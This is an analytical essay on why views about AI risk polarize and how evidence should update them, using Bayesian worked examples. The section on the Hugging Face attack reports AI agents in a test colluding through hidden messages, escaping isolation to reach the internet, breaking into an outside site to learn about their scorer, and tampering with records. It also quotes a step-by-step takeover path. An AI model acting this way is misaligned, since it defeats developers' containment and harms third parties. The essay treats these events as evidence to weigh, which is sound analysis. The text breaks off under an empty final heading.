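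When American state legislators began writing AI laws, their parties gave them few cues about which positions to take. For *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Early bills won support from both parties partly because their sponsors relied on academics and avoided topics that already divided the parties. Cooperation became harder as lobbyists coordinated their efforts and legislators considered tougher rules. Tougher rules can also divide people who disagree about the size of government, so party cues may not explain all of the change.

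Voters haven't always followed their leaders' cues, either. Republican leaders twice tried to add preemption to bills that Congress had to pass, but the Institute for Family Studies (2026) reports that voters of both parties overwhelmingly opposed preemption in its three 2025 polls. The institute opposes preemption, and its choice of questions may have increased the opposition it found, but Republican voters didn't adopt their leaders' position as readily as Cohen's students adopted their party's.

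### Disliking people more than their policies

The political scientist Lilliana Mason argued in *I Disrespectfully Agree* (2015) that when Americans' party and ideological identities line up, their bias and anger towards the other side grow more than their differences over issues do. Two people could therefore want similar laws and still refuse to work together.

Americans may be starting to divide by party over AI. Republicans and Democrats had similar views of AI companies in 2024, according to a poll described by The Washington Times (2026). Two years later, Republicans thought better of the companies, while Democrats had almost no favourable view of them. But party made little difference when the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 adults about regulation. Two-thirds thought the government had done too little, according to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their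 Lives Worse*. The two polls used different questions and samples, so they only suggest that the parties have divided faster over the companies than over regulation.

Feelings about the government can also be mistaken for opinions about AI. Pew Research Center (2025) found in March that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to trust the United States to regulate AI effectively. Trump had just returned to office, so some respondents may have been judging him.

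Among people who work on AI, calling someone a "doomer" turns a disagreement into a judgement of character. Jasmine Sun, a journalist who studies Silicon Valley's subcultures, told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in a June 2026 interview that accelerationists who use the word as an insult have in mind a passive pessimist who would have stopped the Industrial Revolution. An engineer who supports mandatory testing might keep that to herself so that colleagues don't see her that way. Sun bases her account on conversations and parties, so it can't show how common this is.

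People can also dislike a group because they disagree with it. *Policy basis of group sentiments* examines whether people like a social group more when they share its policy views, and cites evidence that opinions on culture-war issues can change which party someone identifies with. A safety advocate could dislike accelerationists because she thinks their policies could kill her children, even if she doesn't identify with any group herself.

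### Money and careers

Critics suspect AI companies of profiting from their own warnings. Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is one version of this suspicion. Huamani (2026) mentions another in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, that companies talk about a threat to humanity to make their products seem all-powerful.

Optimists have money at stake too. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) points out that Trump's order for a "minimally burdensome" national framework made Sacks, himself an AI investor, partly responsible for proposing it. Andreessen Horowitz, which also invests in AI, soon released its own proposal. Under light rules, companies backed by such investors could spend less on compliance and release products sooner.

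Investors in AI and paid safety researchers both have a financial interest in their opinions, but that doesn't show that the interest produced the opinions. Someone who already expects AI to do enormous good has a reason to invest in it, and someone who already fears AI has a reason to take a job in safety research, where her salary may depend on donors who share her fear.

Views are more informative when people give something up for them. thezvi reports that Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google, where he enjoyed working on chips that would make AI faster and cheaper, because he thought AI was already advancing too quickly. His resignation is hard to explain as marketing for Google. An investor would deserve similar credit if she had defended light regulation long before she owned any AI shares, or if she defended it for industries in which she has no stake.

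thezvi also argues that companies can't be using fear as marketing, because they discourage their own employees from talking about extinction. This is a good reply to the claim that the whole industry is performing. But a company could still benefit when its chief executive gives a general warning and lose when an engineer describes the company itself as reckless, so it might encourage one and discourage the other.

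Careers can also separate people without changing anyone's mind. According to Qureshi's interview with Sun, skilled researchers are scarce, and the low status of caution puts some young people off safety work. Resignations have a similar effect. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 researchers are worried about catastrophe and ten of the worried ones leave. The worried share falls from 30% to 22%, even though nobody's beliefs have changed.

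### Silence under pressure

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misstating one's preferences in public because of social pressure. It can hide a widespread opinion until a small event reveals it. Suppose ten researchers all want AI development to slow down. The first will say so publicly once one other person has, the second once two have, and so on up to ten. At first nobody speaks. If an eleventh colleague resigns in protest, the first researcher joins her, which makes two critics and persuades the second, and so on until all ten have spoken. If the second researcher had needed three critics instead of two, only the first would have spoken, and an observer would have concluded that almost everyone was content.

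In September 2026, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic looked like the start of such a chain. Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Huamani reports that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Coxon also said that some people who work on AI believe it could threaten human life by the end of the decade, and he denied that his warning was a marketing stunt. thezvi uses the term "preference cascade" for the wave of public warnings that included O'Callahan's departure.

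That description is right only if the people who spoke up already held the same views and hid them. Coxon hadn't hidden his completely, since he signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July. Others may have changed their minds after the Hugging Face attack that month. People would issue more public warnings whether they had new evidence or new courage.

Interviews with AI lab staff give some direct evidence of pressure. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, published conversations with current and former employees about existential risk. According to thezvi, such interviews tend to feature former employees because cultural pressure and sometimes a lack of permission discourage current ones from taking part, especially at Anthropic. He is a committed advocate of slowing down and gives this account second-hand. Nearly a quarter of the July letter's signatories withheld their names, which gives his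 account some support, though they may have had various reasons.

Sun's off-the-record interviews suggest that fear of extinction is not the only view people at the laboratories keep private. When she asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old, nearly all the researchers told her they had no idea, and many expected few jobs to be left. She also heard views that would embarrass accelerationists. One person at a workshop worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, might still be in charge after AGI arrives. Sun doesn't think this view is common in the laboratories. Still, people evidently express opinions at both extremes in private that few would state publicly.

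Dan Hendrycks reportedly claimed that some groups agreed with a statement but were afraid to sign it. The claim is unverified and nearly impossible to check, because groups that were afraid to sign would probably be afraid to confirm it too. Anyone who organises a statement also has a motive to believe that it has more support than the signatures show.

A researcher could measure the pressure by asking a company's staff about risk, with a random half answering anonymously and the other half under their names. If the anonymous half gave much higher estimates, the most likely reason would be that staff feared the consequences of giving high estimates openly.

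### Reasoning from a shared belief about risk

The social explanations may understate how much people reason for themselves. Someone who thinks AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone has good reasons to support mandatory testing, work with others who support it, distrust those who want to go faster and turn down a job building larger models. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million has reasons to do the opposite. Both would end up with like-minded colleagues, allies and employers without copying anyone's opinion.

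Roytburg and Miller suggest that arguments of this kind led to the separation they measured. Ethics researchers consider extinction a distraction from present harms, while engineers complain that calls for justice are hard to turn into changes to a model. If these disagreements came first, they produced the separate networks.

Neither explanation is enough on its own. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* take very different views of superintelligence but support many of the same policies. And if voters simply followed their party, Republican voters would have supported preemption. How much each process contributes is an open question. A single survey can't answer it, because people's beliefs and friendships already match by the time they are surveyed, but the two explanations make different predictions about change.

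| What happens | If people reason from a belief about risk | If people follow their camp |
|---|---|---|
| Someone lowers her estimate of the risk | Her support for mandatory testing weakens, even if her allies' doesn't | Her support lasts until her allies change their minds |
| Her allies endorse an unfamiliar AI law | She still judges it by its effect on the risk | She supports it whatever it contains |
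| A dispute arises that has no bearing on catastrophe, such as copyright | Her camp doesn't predict her view | Her camp predicts her view |
| She moves to a company in the other camp | Her views changed before the move | Her views change after it |

Testing most of these predictions would require a panel, which is a survey repeated with the same people. Every six months, researchers could ask several hundred AI professionals how large they think the risk is, what they think of a dozen policies, and who their employer and closest collaborators are. The order in which the answers changed would help test the predictions, although an event such as the Hugging Face attack could change several answers at once.

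An experiment like Cohen's could isolate the effect of endorsements. Professionals would read either a strict or a lenient AI bill, randomly presented as endorsed by MIRI, by Andreessen Horowitz or by nobody. If accelerationists preferred the strict bill whenever Andreessen Horowitz appeared to support it, loyalty to their camp would explain most of their preference. The experimenters would also need to vary how much the endorser knew about the subject, because relying on an expert can be a sensible way to judge risk. A camp's influence would be clearest if an ally with no relevant knowledge persuaded people as easily as an expert did.

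## When evidence should change a view

A person who reasons about AI for herself should change her mind when new evidence comes in, whether or not her allies do. How far she should change it depends on how likely the evidence would be if she were right, compared with if she were wrong.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule turns this comparison into arithmetic. It is simplest with odds, where a probability of 25% becomes odds of 1:3.

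odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. For example, someone might think there is a 25% chance that a company's safeguards are weak, and then an auditor finds a serious flaw. If auditors find such flaws at 60% of companies with weak safeguards and 20% of companies with strong ones, the ratio is 3. Multiplying the odds by 3 raises them from 1:3 to 3:3, so the probability rises from 25% to 50%.

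A clean audit would have lowered her estimate to about 14%. Before the audit, she should see a 30% chance of a flaw and a 70% chance of a clean result. Weighted by those chances, the average of 50% and 14% is 25%, her original estimate. The same holds for any evidence, so someone who follows Bayes' rule can't expect it to raise or lower her estimate on average. If she were sure that next month's news would make her more worried, she should be more worried today.

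People on both sides can easily break this rule. An accelerationist might dismiss an impressive new model as a clever product but treat a disappointing one as proof that progress has stopped. A safety advocate might treat an escape from a test as proof of danger and an uneventful test as a sign that the model hid its abilities. Models may sometimes do that, but if an uneventful test makes her more worried, an escape should make her less worried. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Pueyo (2026) asked in *The Dress Rehearsal of AI Killing Us All* whether people should be more scared because an AI had escaped or feel safer because they were still alive. Either answer can be reasonable, as long as the opposite outcome would have moved the person the other way.

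By November 2026 many people in AI safety had gone from worried to extremely alarmed, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Several changes in the same direction don't show that anyone broke the rule, because each piece of news may have been a real surprise. Repeated surveys can help show whether someone did. The panel described in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* recently answered a question about AI's effects by 2040 that it had first answered in summer 2025. If its estimates keep moving the same way for many rounds, its members are probably leaving out something they could have foreseen.

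### GPT-5 and "imminent" AGI

Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Altman said that using it felt like talking to an expert with a doctorate. Users ran into bugs, and OpenAI cut off access to its older models but quickly restored it. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, wrote that the idea of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was "now effectively proven wrong". Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* quotes him and David Sacks, who said the doomers' narratives were wrong. Goldman (2025) noted in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift* that Altman no longer found the term "AGI" useful.

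The disappointing launch was evidence against imminent AGI. In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, Newport pointed out that the breakthroughs of GPT-3 and GPT-4 came from pretraining, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text, and asked whether AI might now stay about as good as it was for a while. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thought imminent AGI and a plateau equally likely, and that a disappointing launch had a 40% chance if AGI was close and an 80% chance under a plateau. After such a launch, the odds of imminent AGI would fall from 1:1 to 1:2, and its probability from a half to a third.

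That is a large change but far from proof. To lower the probability of imminent AGI from 50% to 2%, the disappointment would have to be 49 times as likely under a plateau as under imminent AGI.

Even a ratio of two may be too high, because the launch could have disappointed people for reasons unrelated to the limits of AI. *GPT-5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* argues that OpenAI botched and overhyped the release, although at least two of the models it included were the best of their kind. A commenter quoted in *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress* objected that Krishnan's verdict depended on which model OpenAI chose to call GPT-5. OpenAI gave the name to a cheap, fast model, but could have given it to o3 four months earlier, or to an experimental model that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* attributes much of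 the gloom to people's expectations. If a company that botches launches would have disappointed people 70% of the time with AGI close and 80% of the time under a plateau, the disappointment lowers the probability of imminent AGI only from 50% to 47%.

Later measurements count strongly against a plateau. METR estimates the length of task an AI can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Its January 2026 estimate for GPT-5 was about three and a half hours, and its estimate for an Anthropic model it evaluated in March was at least 16 hours. An undated forecast, *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, cited poor results on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that people find easy. By July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, had verified scores above 97% on the test's first version.

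These gains don't show that AGI is imminent either, since AI could keep improving and still take decades to match people at everything. The table divides the possibilities into three and again uses invented numbers.

| | AGI within a few years | Slower progress | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the launch | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Chance of a disappointing launch | 40% | 50% | 80% |
| Probability after the launch | 21% | 36% | 43% |
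| Chance of rapid gains over the next year | 90% | 70% | 10% |
| Probability after the launch and the gains | 40% | 51% | 9% |

The gains make the plateau the least likely possibility instead of the most likely, but slower progress, at 51%, is still more likely than imminent AGI. A safety advocate who says the later results prove AGI is near would repeat Krishnan's mistake in the other direction.

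Some of the newest evidence is hard to use because few people can see it. On 5 November 2026, METR reported that AI development at Anthropic, as measured by scores on well-specified tests, was moving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company, but Anthropic redacted the most important data. Outside readers therefore have to ask how likely METR would be to reach this conclusion if it were false, instead of judging the data themselves. Mother Jones notes that critics doubt METR's independence because it needs Anthropic's cooperation. An Anthropic co-founder agreed with many of the conclusions, but his agreement adds little because a company that sells AI has reasons to say that AI speeds up research.

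### Years without a catastrophe

A person might also become less worried because nothing terrible has happened. Suppose she thinks AI has either a 10% or a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The probability of three quiet years is 0.9³, or 73%, if the chance is 10%, and 0.99³, or 97%, if it is 1%. The likelihood ratio is about 1.33, so if she began with even odds, she should now give the 1% figure a probability of 57%. She would need about 24 quiet years for a ratio of ten.

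Three quiet years count heavily against the view that disaster would come almost at once. If the yearly hazard were 50%, the chance of getting through three years would be only 12.5%, and the likelihood ratio in favour of the 1% hazard would be nearly eight. But for a danger that comes only from systems nobody has built yet, the ratio is exactly 1, because both the worried and the unworried would have predicted a quiet start.

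In *What if We’re Already “Solving” Alignment?*, Hanania (2026) gives a reason to take the quiet years more seriously. He observes that, outside medicine, the risks of a groundbreaking technology usually appear soon after people start using it. Cars, railways and aeroplanes killed people almost immediately. If AI follows this pattern and is capable of causing a great disaster, it should already have caused some smaller ones. The argument is stronger for ordinary accidents, which become more common as more people use a machine, than for loss of control, which would depend on how capable the most advanced systems are.

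### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could break into software. In the test, ExploitGym, an AI agent is given a program with a known weakness and has to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company used fewer safeguards than in its public products to learn what the models could do. It still meant to keep most of the agents apart from one another and off the internet.

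The agents got around both restrictions. They left messages for one another in a service meant to supply them with software, and they reached the internet through it. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, studied the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents used the messages to help one another cheat and that 700 of them joined the attack.

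Another investigator, Ajeya Cotra, had assumed that the agents wanted to steal the answers. Cotra explains in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that they had already found a way to work out the answer to any task. Their messages show that they expected the automated scorer to check how they got their answers, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the scorer. But OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check the method, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

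OpenAI also found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among the 198, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that may have had no solution.

People at OpenAI could have stopped the Hugging Face breach earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet, but the managers who dealt with a related outage in July didn't know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warnings. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before anyone had traced it to OpenAI. OpenAI's own alarm went off three days after the announcement.

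### What the attack is evidence for

The attack proves that agents can exceed limits their developer meant to enforce, and that a leading company can overlook this for weeks. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents built on current systems will stay inside their test environments.

Some commentators object to describing the AI as "going rogue". Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, says that OpenAI hadn't restricted the agents properly and that the agents followed a logical path to an outside server. The media researcher Johannes Klingebiel, quoted in Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, thinks the phrase lets a company blame the model for the company's own failed experiment. These are good reasons to hold OpenAI responsible, but they don't weaken the claim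 about limits, because the agents still got past the barrier OpenAI built, and other companies will build bad barriers too.

Hanania compares the test to crashing cars with their seatbelts and airbags removed, which would make any car look deadly. The comparison fits the safeguards that OpenAI had deliberately reduced, but not the isolation, which OpenAI had left in place and was relying on. A closer comparison would be a crash test in which the car also broke through the wall of the test site and hit a neighbour's house. People would learn little from that about how safe the car was with its seatbelts on, but they would learn that the wall couldn't contain it.

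The attack gives much weaker support to the claim that AI will cause human extinction. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an incident like this had a 60% chance of happening by now if AI will eventually cause extinction, and 40% if it won't. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so someone who had put extinction at 5% should move to about 7%. The ratio is low because plenty of people who don't expect extinction did expect AI agents to cheat. OpenAI's account includes an old example of a program that learned to circle a boat-racing course collecting points instead of finishing the race.

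Cotra writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This describes a distance, so it doesn't mean that a takeover has a 50% chance of happening. She lists further steps that would have to follow:

- agents set up a hidden, lasting presence inside an AI company, which she thinks they will probably be capable of within six months
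- they draw in newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect them
- the company hands over so much work that the agents control it
- governments and armed forces depend on these systems enough for the agents to seize power

If each step had a 50% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the whole sequence would have a 6% chance. At 80% for each step, it would have a 41% chance. People who agree completely about what happened in July can therefore disagree widely about how likely takeover is, because they disagree about the later steps.

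Cotra had been badly wrong about the number of agents, their goals and their attempts to tamper with their own records, so her surprise gave her good reason to revise how she thinks agents behave. But surprise alone doesn't make evidence strong. An event that is equally unexpected whether a claim is true or false shouldn't change anyone's opinion of that claim.

Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* objects that the risk of extinction is "completely unquantifiable" and that percentages only make guesses look like mathematics. Nobody can measure the 60% and 40% above, but trying other numbers shows how much the answer depends on them. With any likelihood ratio from 1.1 to 3, someone who began at 5% should end between about 5.5% and 14%. Someone who jumped from 5% to near certainty because of this attack would need a much higher ratio, and should be able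 to explain why such an attack would almost never happen in a world where humanity survives.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* treats the attack as an "indication", meaning documented evidence that a worrying pattern occurs in practice. It avoids probabilities and has a separate scale of warning levels, from normal operation to a fundamental loss of control. Keeping the two separate lets readers take an incident seriously without treating it as a sign that the worst outcome is near.

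### Being right about everything

Joshi argues in *What Are the Chances You’re Right About Everything?* that people who agree with their political side on a long list of unrelated issues should become less confident in those views.

Joshi's examples come from American politics and include abortion, carbon taxes, gun control and the minimum wage. A person's answer to one of these questions doesn't commit them to an answer on the others, yet people's answers are correlated. If one side is right about all of them, the other is wrong about all of them, and Joshi thinks this needs an explanation. People who know no physics would still get about half the answers right on a difficult true-or-false physics exam, so ignorance alone wouldn't explain why one side was wrong about everything. Its members would have to be what he calls "anti-reliable", meaning drawn towards falsehood on one subject after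 another. He finds it more plausible that neither side is right about everything and that both picked up many of their opinions for reasons unrelated to whether they are true.

Someone who is 80% reliable on each of six independent questions has a 0.8⁶, or 26%, chance of being right about all six. This alone doesn't require her to give up any of the six opinions, since each has an 80% chance of being true. Joshi argues, however, that doubts about how she came to hold the package are a reason to lower her confidence in the individual opinions too.

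Hedden disputes Joshi's conclusion in *The Rational Partisan*. In the paper's example, many people think independently about six yes-or-no questions, and each person is 80% reliable on each question. They make different mistakes, so their answers cluster around the correct set, which is four times as common as any particular set with one error. Other people copy a randomly chosen leader and form a second cluster around that leader's answers. Someone who learns that she is at the centre of one of the clusters, but not which one, has about a 50% chance of being right on all six questions, up from 26%.

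In Hedden's model, her confidence in her answer to any question that divides the clusters still falls from 80% to about 50%. Both changes are possible because her answers are now right or wrong together. She can get out of this position by looking at the evidence on each question, or by asking whether she worked out her opinions or copied them. The model also depends on there being a good number of independent and fairly reliable people, which the research on party cues gives some reason to doubt.

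Joshi's argument applies only to unrelated questions, and many questions in AI policy are related. He gives the example of an engineer who has the wrong figure for the moon's gravity and so gets every calculation about a landing wrong. Her errors occur together because they have one cause. Similarly, someone who thinks people may lose control of advanced AI has a reason to support mandatory testing, a power to block dangerous models, limits on open-weight models and a halt to self-improving AI. That belief has almost no bearing on whether AI companies should pay for copyrighted books or who should pay for a data centre's electricity.

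| How the six answers are related | Chance of being right about all six |
|---|---|
| Six independent questions, each 80% reliable | 26% |
| One belief settles four, and two are independent | 51% |
| The same, but each of the four also needs a premise that is 90% reliable | 34% |
| One belief settles all six | 80% |

The row with the extra premises is probably the most realistic. Joshi points out that a general principle rarely settles a policy by itself, because people who accept it can still disagree about the facts. Someone who fears loss of control might oppose limits on open-weight models because outside researchers need those models for safety work.

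If someone supports four policies because she fears losing control of advanced AI, strong evidence that people can control it should weaken her support for all four. If she would keep them all anyway, that fear wasn't what connected them. Converse described this kind of linked change as dynamic constraint. Joshi's challenge applies to someone who claims a unifying principle but doesn't show it.

Joshi's argument hardly applies to many AI researchers, because they don't hold either side's whole package of views. He says that someone with a mixture of both sides' views escapes this problem, though she could have formed them badly in some other way. He recommends that people who do hold a package lower their confidence or read more of the other side's evidence, since swapping a few opinions at random wouldn't help. In *Zetetic Intransigence and Democratic Participation* (2025), Joshi considers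 what to do when opponents refuse to change how they gather evidence, and finds no fully satisfying answer.

### When an equal disagrees

Even a single disagreement can be a reason for doubt. Philosophers call someone your "epistemic peer" if she is as careful and sensible as you and has studied the same information. If two peers add up the same column of numbers and get different totals, neither has much reason to trust her own answer more than the other's.

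On the "equal weight view", two equally qualified people who disagree should each give the other's opinion as much weight as their own. They still have to decide how to combine their estimates. If one puts the probability of extinction at 1% and the other at 25%, the average is 13%. If they instead multiply their odds, take the square root, and convert the result back to a probability, they get about 5.5%.

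The philosopher Adam Elga explained in 2007 why opponents in large disputes may not count as peers. As Joshi describes Elga's account, you should judge how likely someone is to be right about a question without using your own reasoning on it. Two accountants who disagree about a sum can do this easily, because they have years of other sums to go by. But a safety advocate and an accelerationist who disagree about extinction usually also disagree about many connected questions, such as whether AIs will develop their own goals. The safety advocate may set aside her opinion on extinction and still think her opponent is wrong about all of those other questions.

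This is reasonable, but it also makes any serious opponent easy to dismiss. Forecasting records on other subjects would be a fairer test, because neither side can dispute a forecast that has already come true or failed. Most of the sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study had excellent records of this kind, while the concerned participants generally knew more about AI. Neither advantage clearly outweighs the other, which may help explain why their discussions changed so few minds.

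Thomas Kelly argued in 2005 that the original evidence still matters after people discover that they disagree. Hedden uses this point to defend someone who remains confident because the evidence does support her answer. If one accountant has added correctly and the other hasn't, the figures still support the first one's total, but both accountants think they added correctly. Kelly's view is easiest to apply where people can check the work again, as they can with a benchmark score. It helps less with estimating the probability of extinction, where much of the evidence consists of arguments that each side has already judged.

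### Moving apart on the same evidence

People can see the same evidence and become more divided without either side being irrational. The psychologists Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp showed in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (2014) that people with different background beliefs can follow Bayes' rule perfectly and still draw opposite conclusions from the same fact.

OpenAI's announcement in July that its models had attacked Hugging Face could have had this effect. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called the story "primarily" public relations. In Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*, he argued that OpenAI advertises how dangerous its technology is to make it look powerful and worth large investments. Suppose two people each begin with a 20% probability that OpenAI's models are very dangerous.

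| | Trusts the company | Suspects marketing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the announcement if the models are very dangerous | 60% | 20% |
| Chance of the announcement if they aren't | 20% | 30% |
| Likelihood ratio | 3 | 0.67 |
| Probability after the announcement | 43% | 14% |

The suspicious person thinks that a company with dangerous models would hide an attack, while one with ordinary models would exaggerate it. Neither this person nor a more trusting one has made a mistake in reasoning, and repeating the announcement to them would only push their views further apart. Evidence about the company's honesty could bring them closer. METR and Redwood Research published their findings in August, after Thickstun spoke, and Hugging Face had reported the break-in before OpenAI said anything. Both the findings and the earlier report count against the idea that OpenAI invented the story to promote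 itself, although the investigators relied on OpenAI for their data.

In *Rational Polarization*, the philosopher Dorst recalls that when he left for a liberal university in a liberal city, he could predict with some confidence that he would become more liberal. That seems to break the rule against expecting evidence to move you in a known direction. Dorst argues that such shifts, usually explained as people irrationally adopting their friends' beliefs, can be rational when the evidence is ambiguous. Evidence is ambiguous when a reasonable person can't be sure how strongly it supports a conclusion.

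A safety researcher checking a company's safety report might think there is a 50% chance that it contains a flaw, and that she would find the flaw half the time if it did. If she finds one, her estimate rises to 100%. If she doesn't, she may be unsure whether the report is sound or she missed something, and so lower her estimate only to 45%. On average, she will end up at about 59%, more suspicious than when she began. An engineer who is better at spotting reasons why safeguards would work could read the same report and become more confident in it.

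A critic could reply that the researcher knows how often she misses flaws and should therefore drop to a third, which would bring the average back to 50%. This objection is convincing if she does know. But with a new kind of AI system, she usually won't have a record of past searches to work that out from.

Trusting one's own side can also be sensible to some extent. *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information* (2024) argues that people may trust their allies more because they think their allies are more likely to be right, not out of loyalty. Someone who has concluded that AI is dangerous will naturally think better of the judgement of others who reached the same conclusion. But she may then count their agreement as new evidence, even though it was her reason for trusting them.

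Phenomenal World compares polarisation to overfishing, in which each boat makes a sensible choice but together they empty the sea. Teaching people to reason better wouldn't solve this kind of problem, because their reasoning didn't cause it. For AI, changing what evidence people get might help more, for example by letting investigators chosen by both camps see the data that Anthropic redacted.

### Estimates, values and policies

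Someone who says the Hugging Face attack changed her mind about AI may mean that she now thinks catastrophe is more likely, that she is less willing to accept the same risk, or that she wants a different law. The attack can justify one of these changes without justifying the others.

Suppose two people accept Scott Aaronson's limit of a 2% chance of extinction in exchange for continued AI development, and both update on the attack using the invented likelihood ratio of 1.5 from earlier. If the first put the chance of extinction at 5% before the attack, she moves to about 7%. She was already above the limit, so her policy stays the same. If the second moves from 1.5% to 2.2%, she crosses the limit and should now want development to stop, although her estimate changed by fewer percentage points. The first person's continued support for the same law therefore doesn't show that she ignored the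 evidence.

Safety advocates faced this accusation after GPT-5. Obsolete describes interviews with 20 people who work on AI safety or governance. Most had come to expect dangerous systems slightly later, but they generally still wanted stronger regulation. Stuart Russell said that the case "isn't about imminence", and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thought that AGI at any time in the next 30 years would justify a great deal of work now. That is a good defence of research and of rules that take years to write, but an emergency halt is much harder to justify if the danger is decades away.

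The case for some policies doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI* calls for holding AI companies legally accountable for their claims. If AGI is far off, those claims could mislead investors. If it is close, a company that can't handle a product launch will soon be responsible for something far more dangerous. Someone who accepts this argument would have no reason to drop the policy because of any benchmark result.

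A higher estimate of risk doesn't show which policy would reduce it. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* goes straight from the summer's incidents to the instruction to "regulate aggressively". Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* also expresses alarm, but questions whether one company should stop by itself. It estimates that removing any single company would slow AI by less than 10%, because its staff and funding would move to competitors. It calls for companies to support a coordinated slowdown and help develop ways to verify it. Evidence that researchers leave the field when their company stops, instead of joining a rival, would weaken the argument against stopping alone, even if it left the probability of catastrophe unchanged.

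Values are different because no likelihood ratio connects an event to the amount of risk a person ought to accept. Events can still affect what people care about. For example, someone who considers that Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test might come to share Häggström's concern about consent. She should then say that her values have changed, because otherwise her opponents will keep offering her data about probabilities. One way she can check is to imagine that her estimate of the risk returned to what it was before July. If she would return to her old policy too, the evidence had changed her estimate; otherwise, she has changed her mind about something else.

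## Changes of position from 2023 to 2026 and what caused them

Between 2023 and 2026, several of the most influential people in AI policy changed what they were asking for. Some may have learned something about AI, and others may have found that their old position had become awkward to hold. Four questions help an observer judge which is more likely:

- Did new evidence come just before the change?
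- Did the person say beforehand what would move them?
- Did the change cost them anything?
- Did a change of incentive come at the same time?

How much people give up to act on a stated view is often the most informative evidence of whether they hold it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of executives who sincerely fear AI would call for regulation in a speech, and so would 80% of those who only want to look responsible. A speech then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, which makes it very weak evidence of sincerity. If half of the sincere executives would also cancel a profitable product, but only a tenth of the others would, a cancellation has a ratio of 5. A new incentive to call for regulation makes a speech even weaker evidence, because it gives insincere executives more reason to make one, but it doesn't show that a particular speaker is insincere.

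### Geoffrey Hinton

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research on neural networks led to today's AI, clearly changed his belief about how soon AI could surpass people. In a 2015 conversation that the *New Yorker* published, he told Bostrom that he expected superintelligence "no sooner than 2070". In May 2023 he left Google and told the *New York Times* that he used to think smarter-than-human AI was "30 to 50 years or even longer away", but no longer did.

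The new evidence was GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. Hinton told *MIT Technology Review* that the largest language models had at most a trillion connections, compared with about 100 trillion in the human brain, yet GPT-4 held far more factual knowledge than any person. He concluded that its way of learning might be better than the brain's. Identical copies of a digital model can also be trained on different material and share everything they learn, whereas people have to teach one another slowly.

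Hinton hadn't said in advance what would change his mind. He gave up a job at Google, but he was 75 and had said he was getting too old for detailed technical work, so leaving was probably a small sacrifice. He also had no obvious new incentive to change his position. Leaving Google removed a reason to stay quiet, though it also brought him a great deal of attention.

In 2015 he had already told Bostrom that political systems would use AI to terrorise people, and that he continued his research because the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". In 2023 he mainly changed his estimate of how soon the danger would come.

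### Elon Musk's move from a pause to a race

Musk's actions changed in 2023, though his beliefs may not have. In March he signed the open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause, and in July he launched an AI company, xAI, to compete with them. He said at the launch that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this didn't seem realistic.

No new evidence that AI was safer came out between March and July. Musk hadn't said that he would build AI if the pause failed, and he had registered xAI as a company about two weeks before the date on the letter. Starting it cost him money, but he could profit from that investment. A change of incentive therefore explains the timing better than a change of belief.

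His explanation makes some sense, and it resembles Anthropic's reason for staying at the front. But if it is true, his belief about risk predicts his actions very poorly, because the same fear led him to support a pause in March and start a competitor in July. When Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026, The Jakarta Post reported that Musk replied "Dario is right". xAI continued to compete with Anthropic.

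### OpenAI's two reversals

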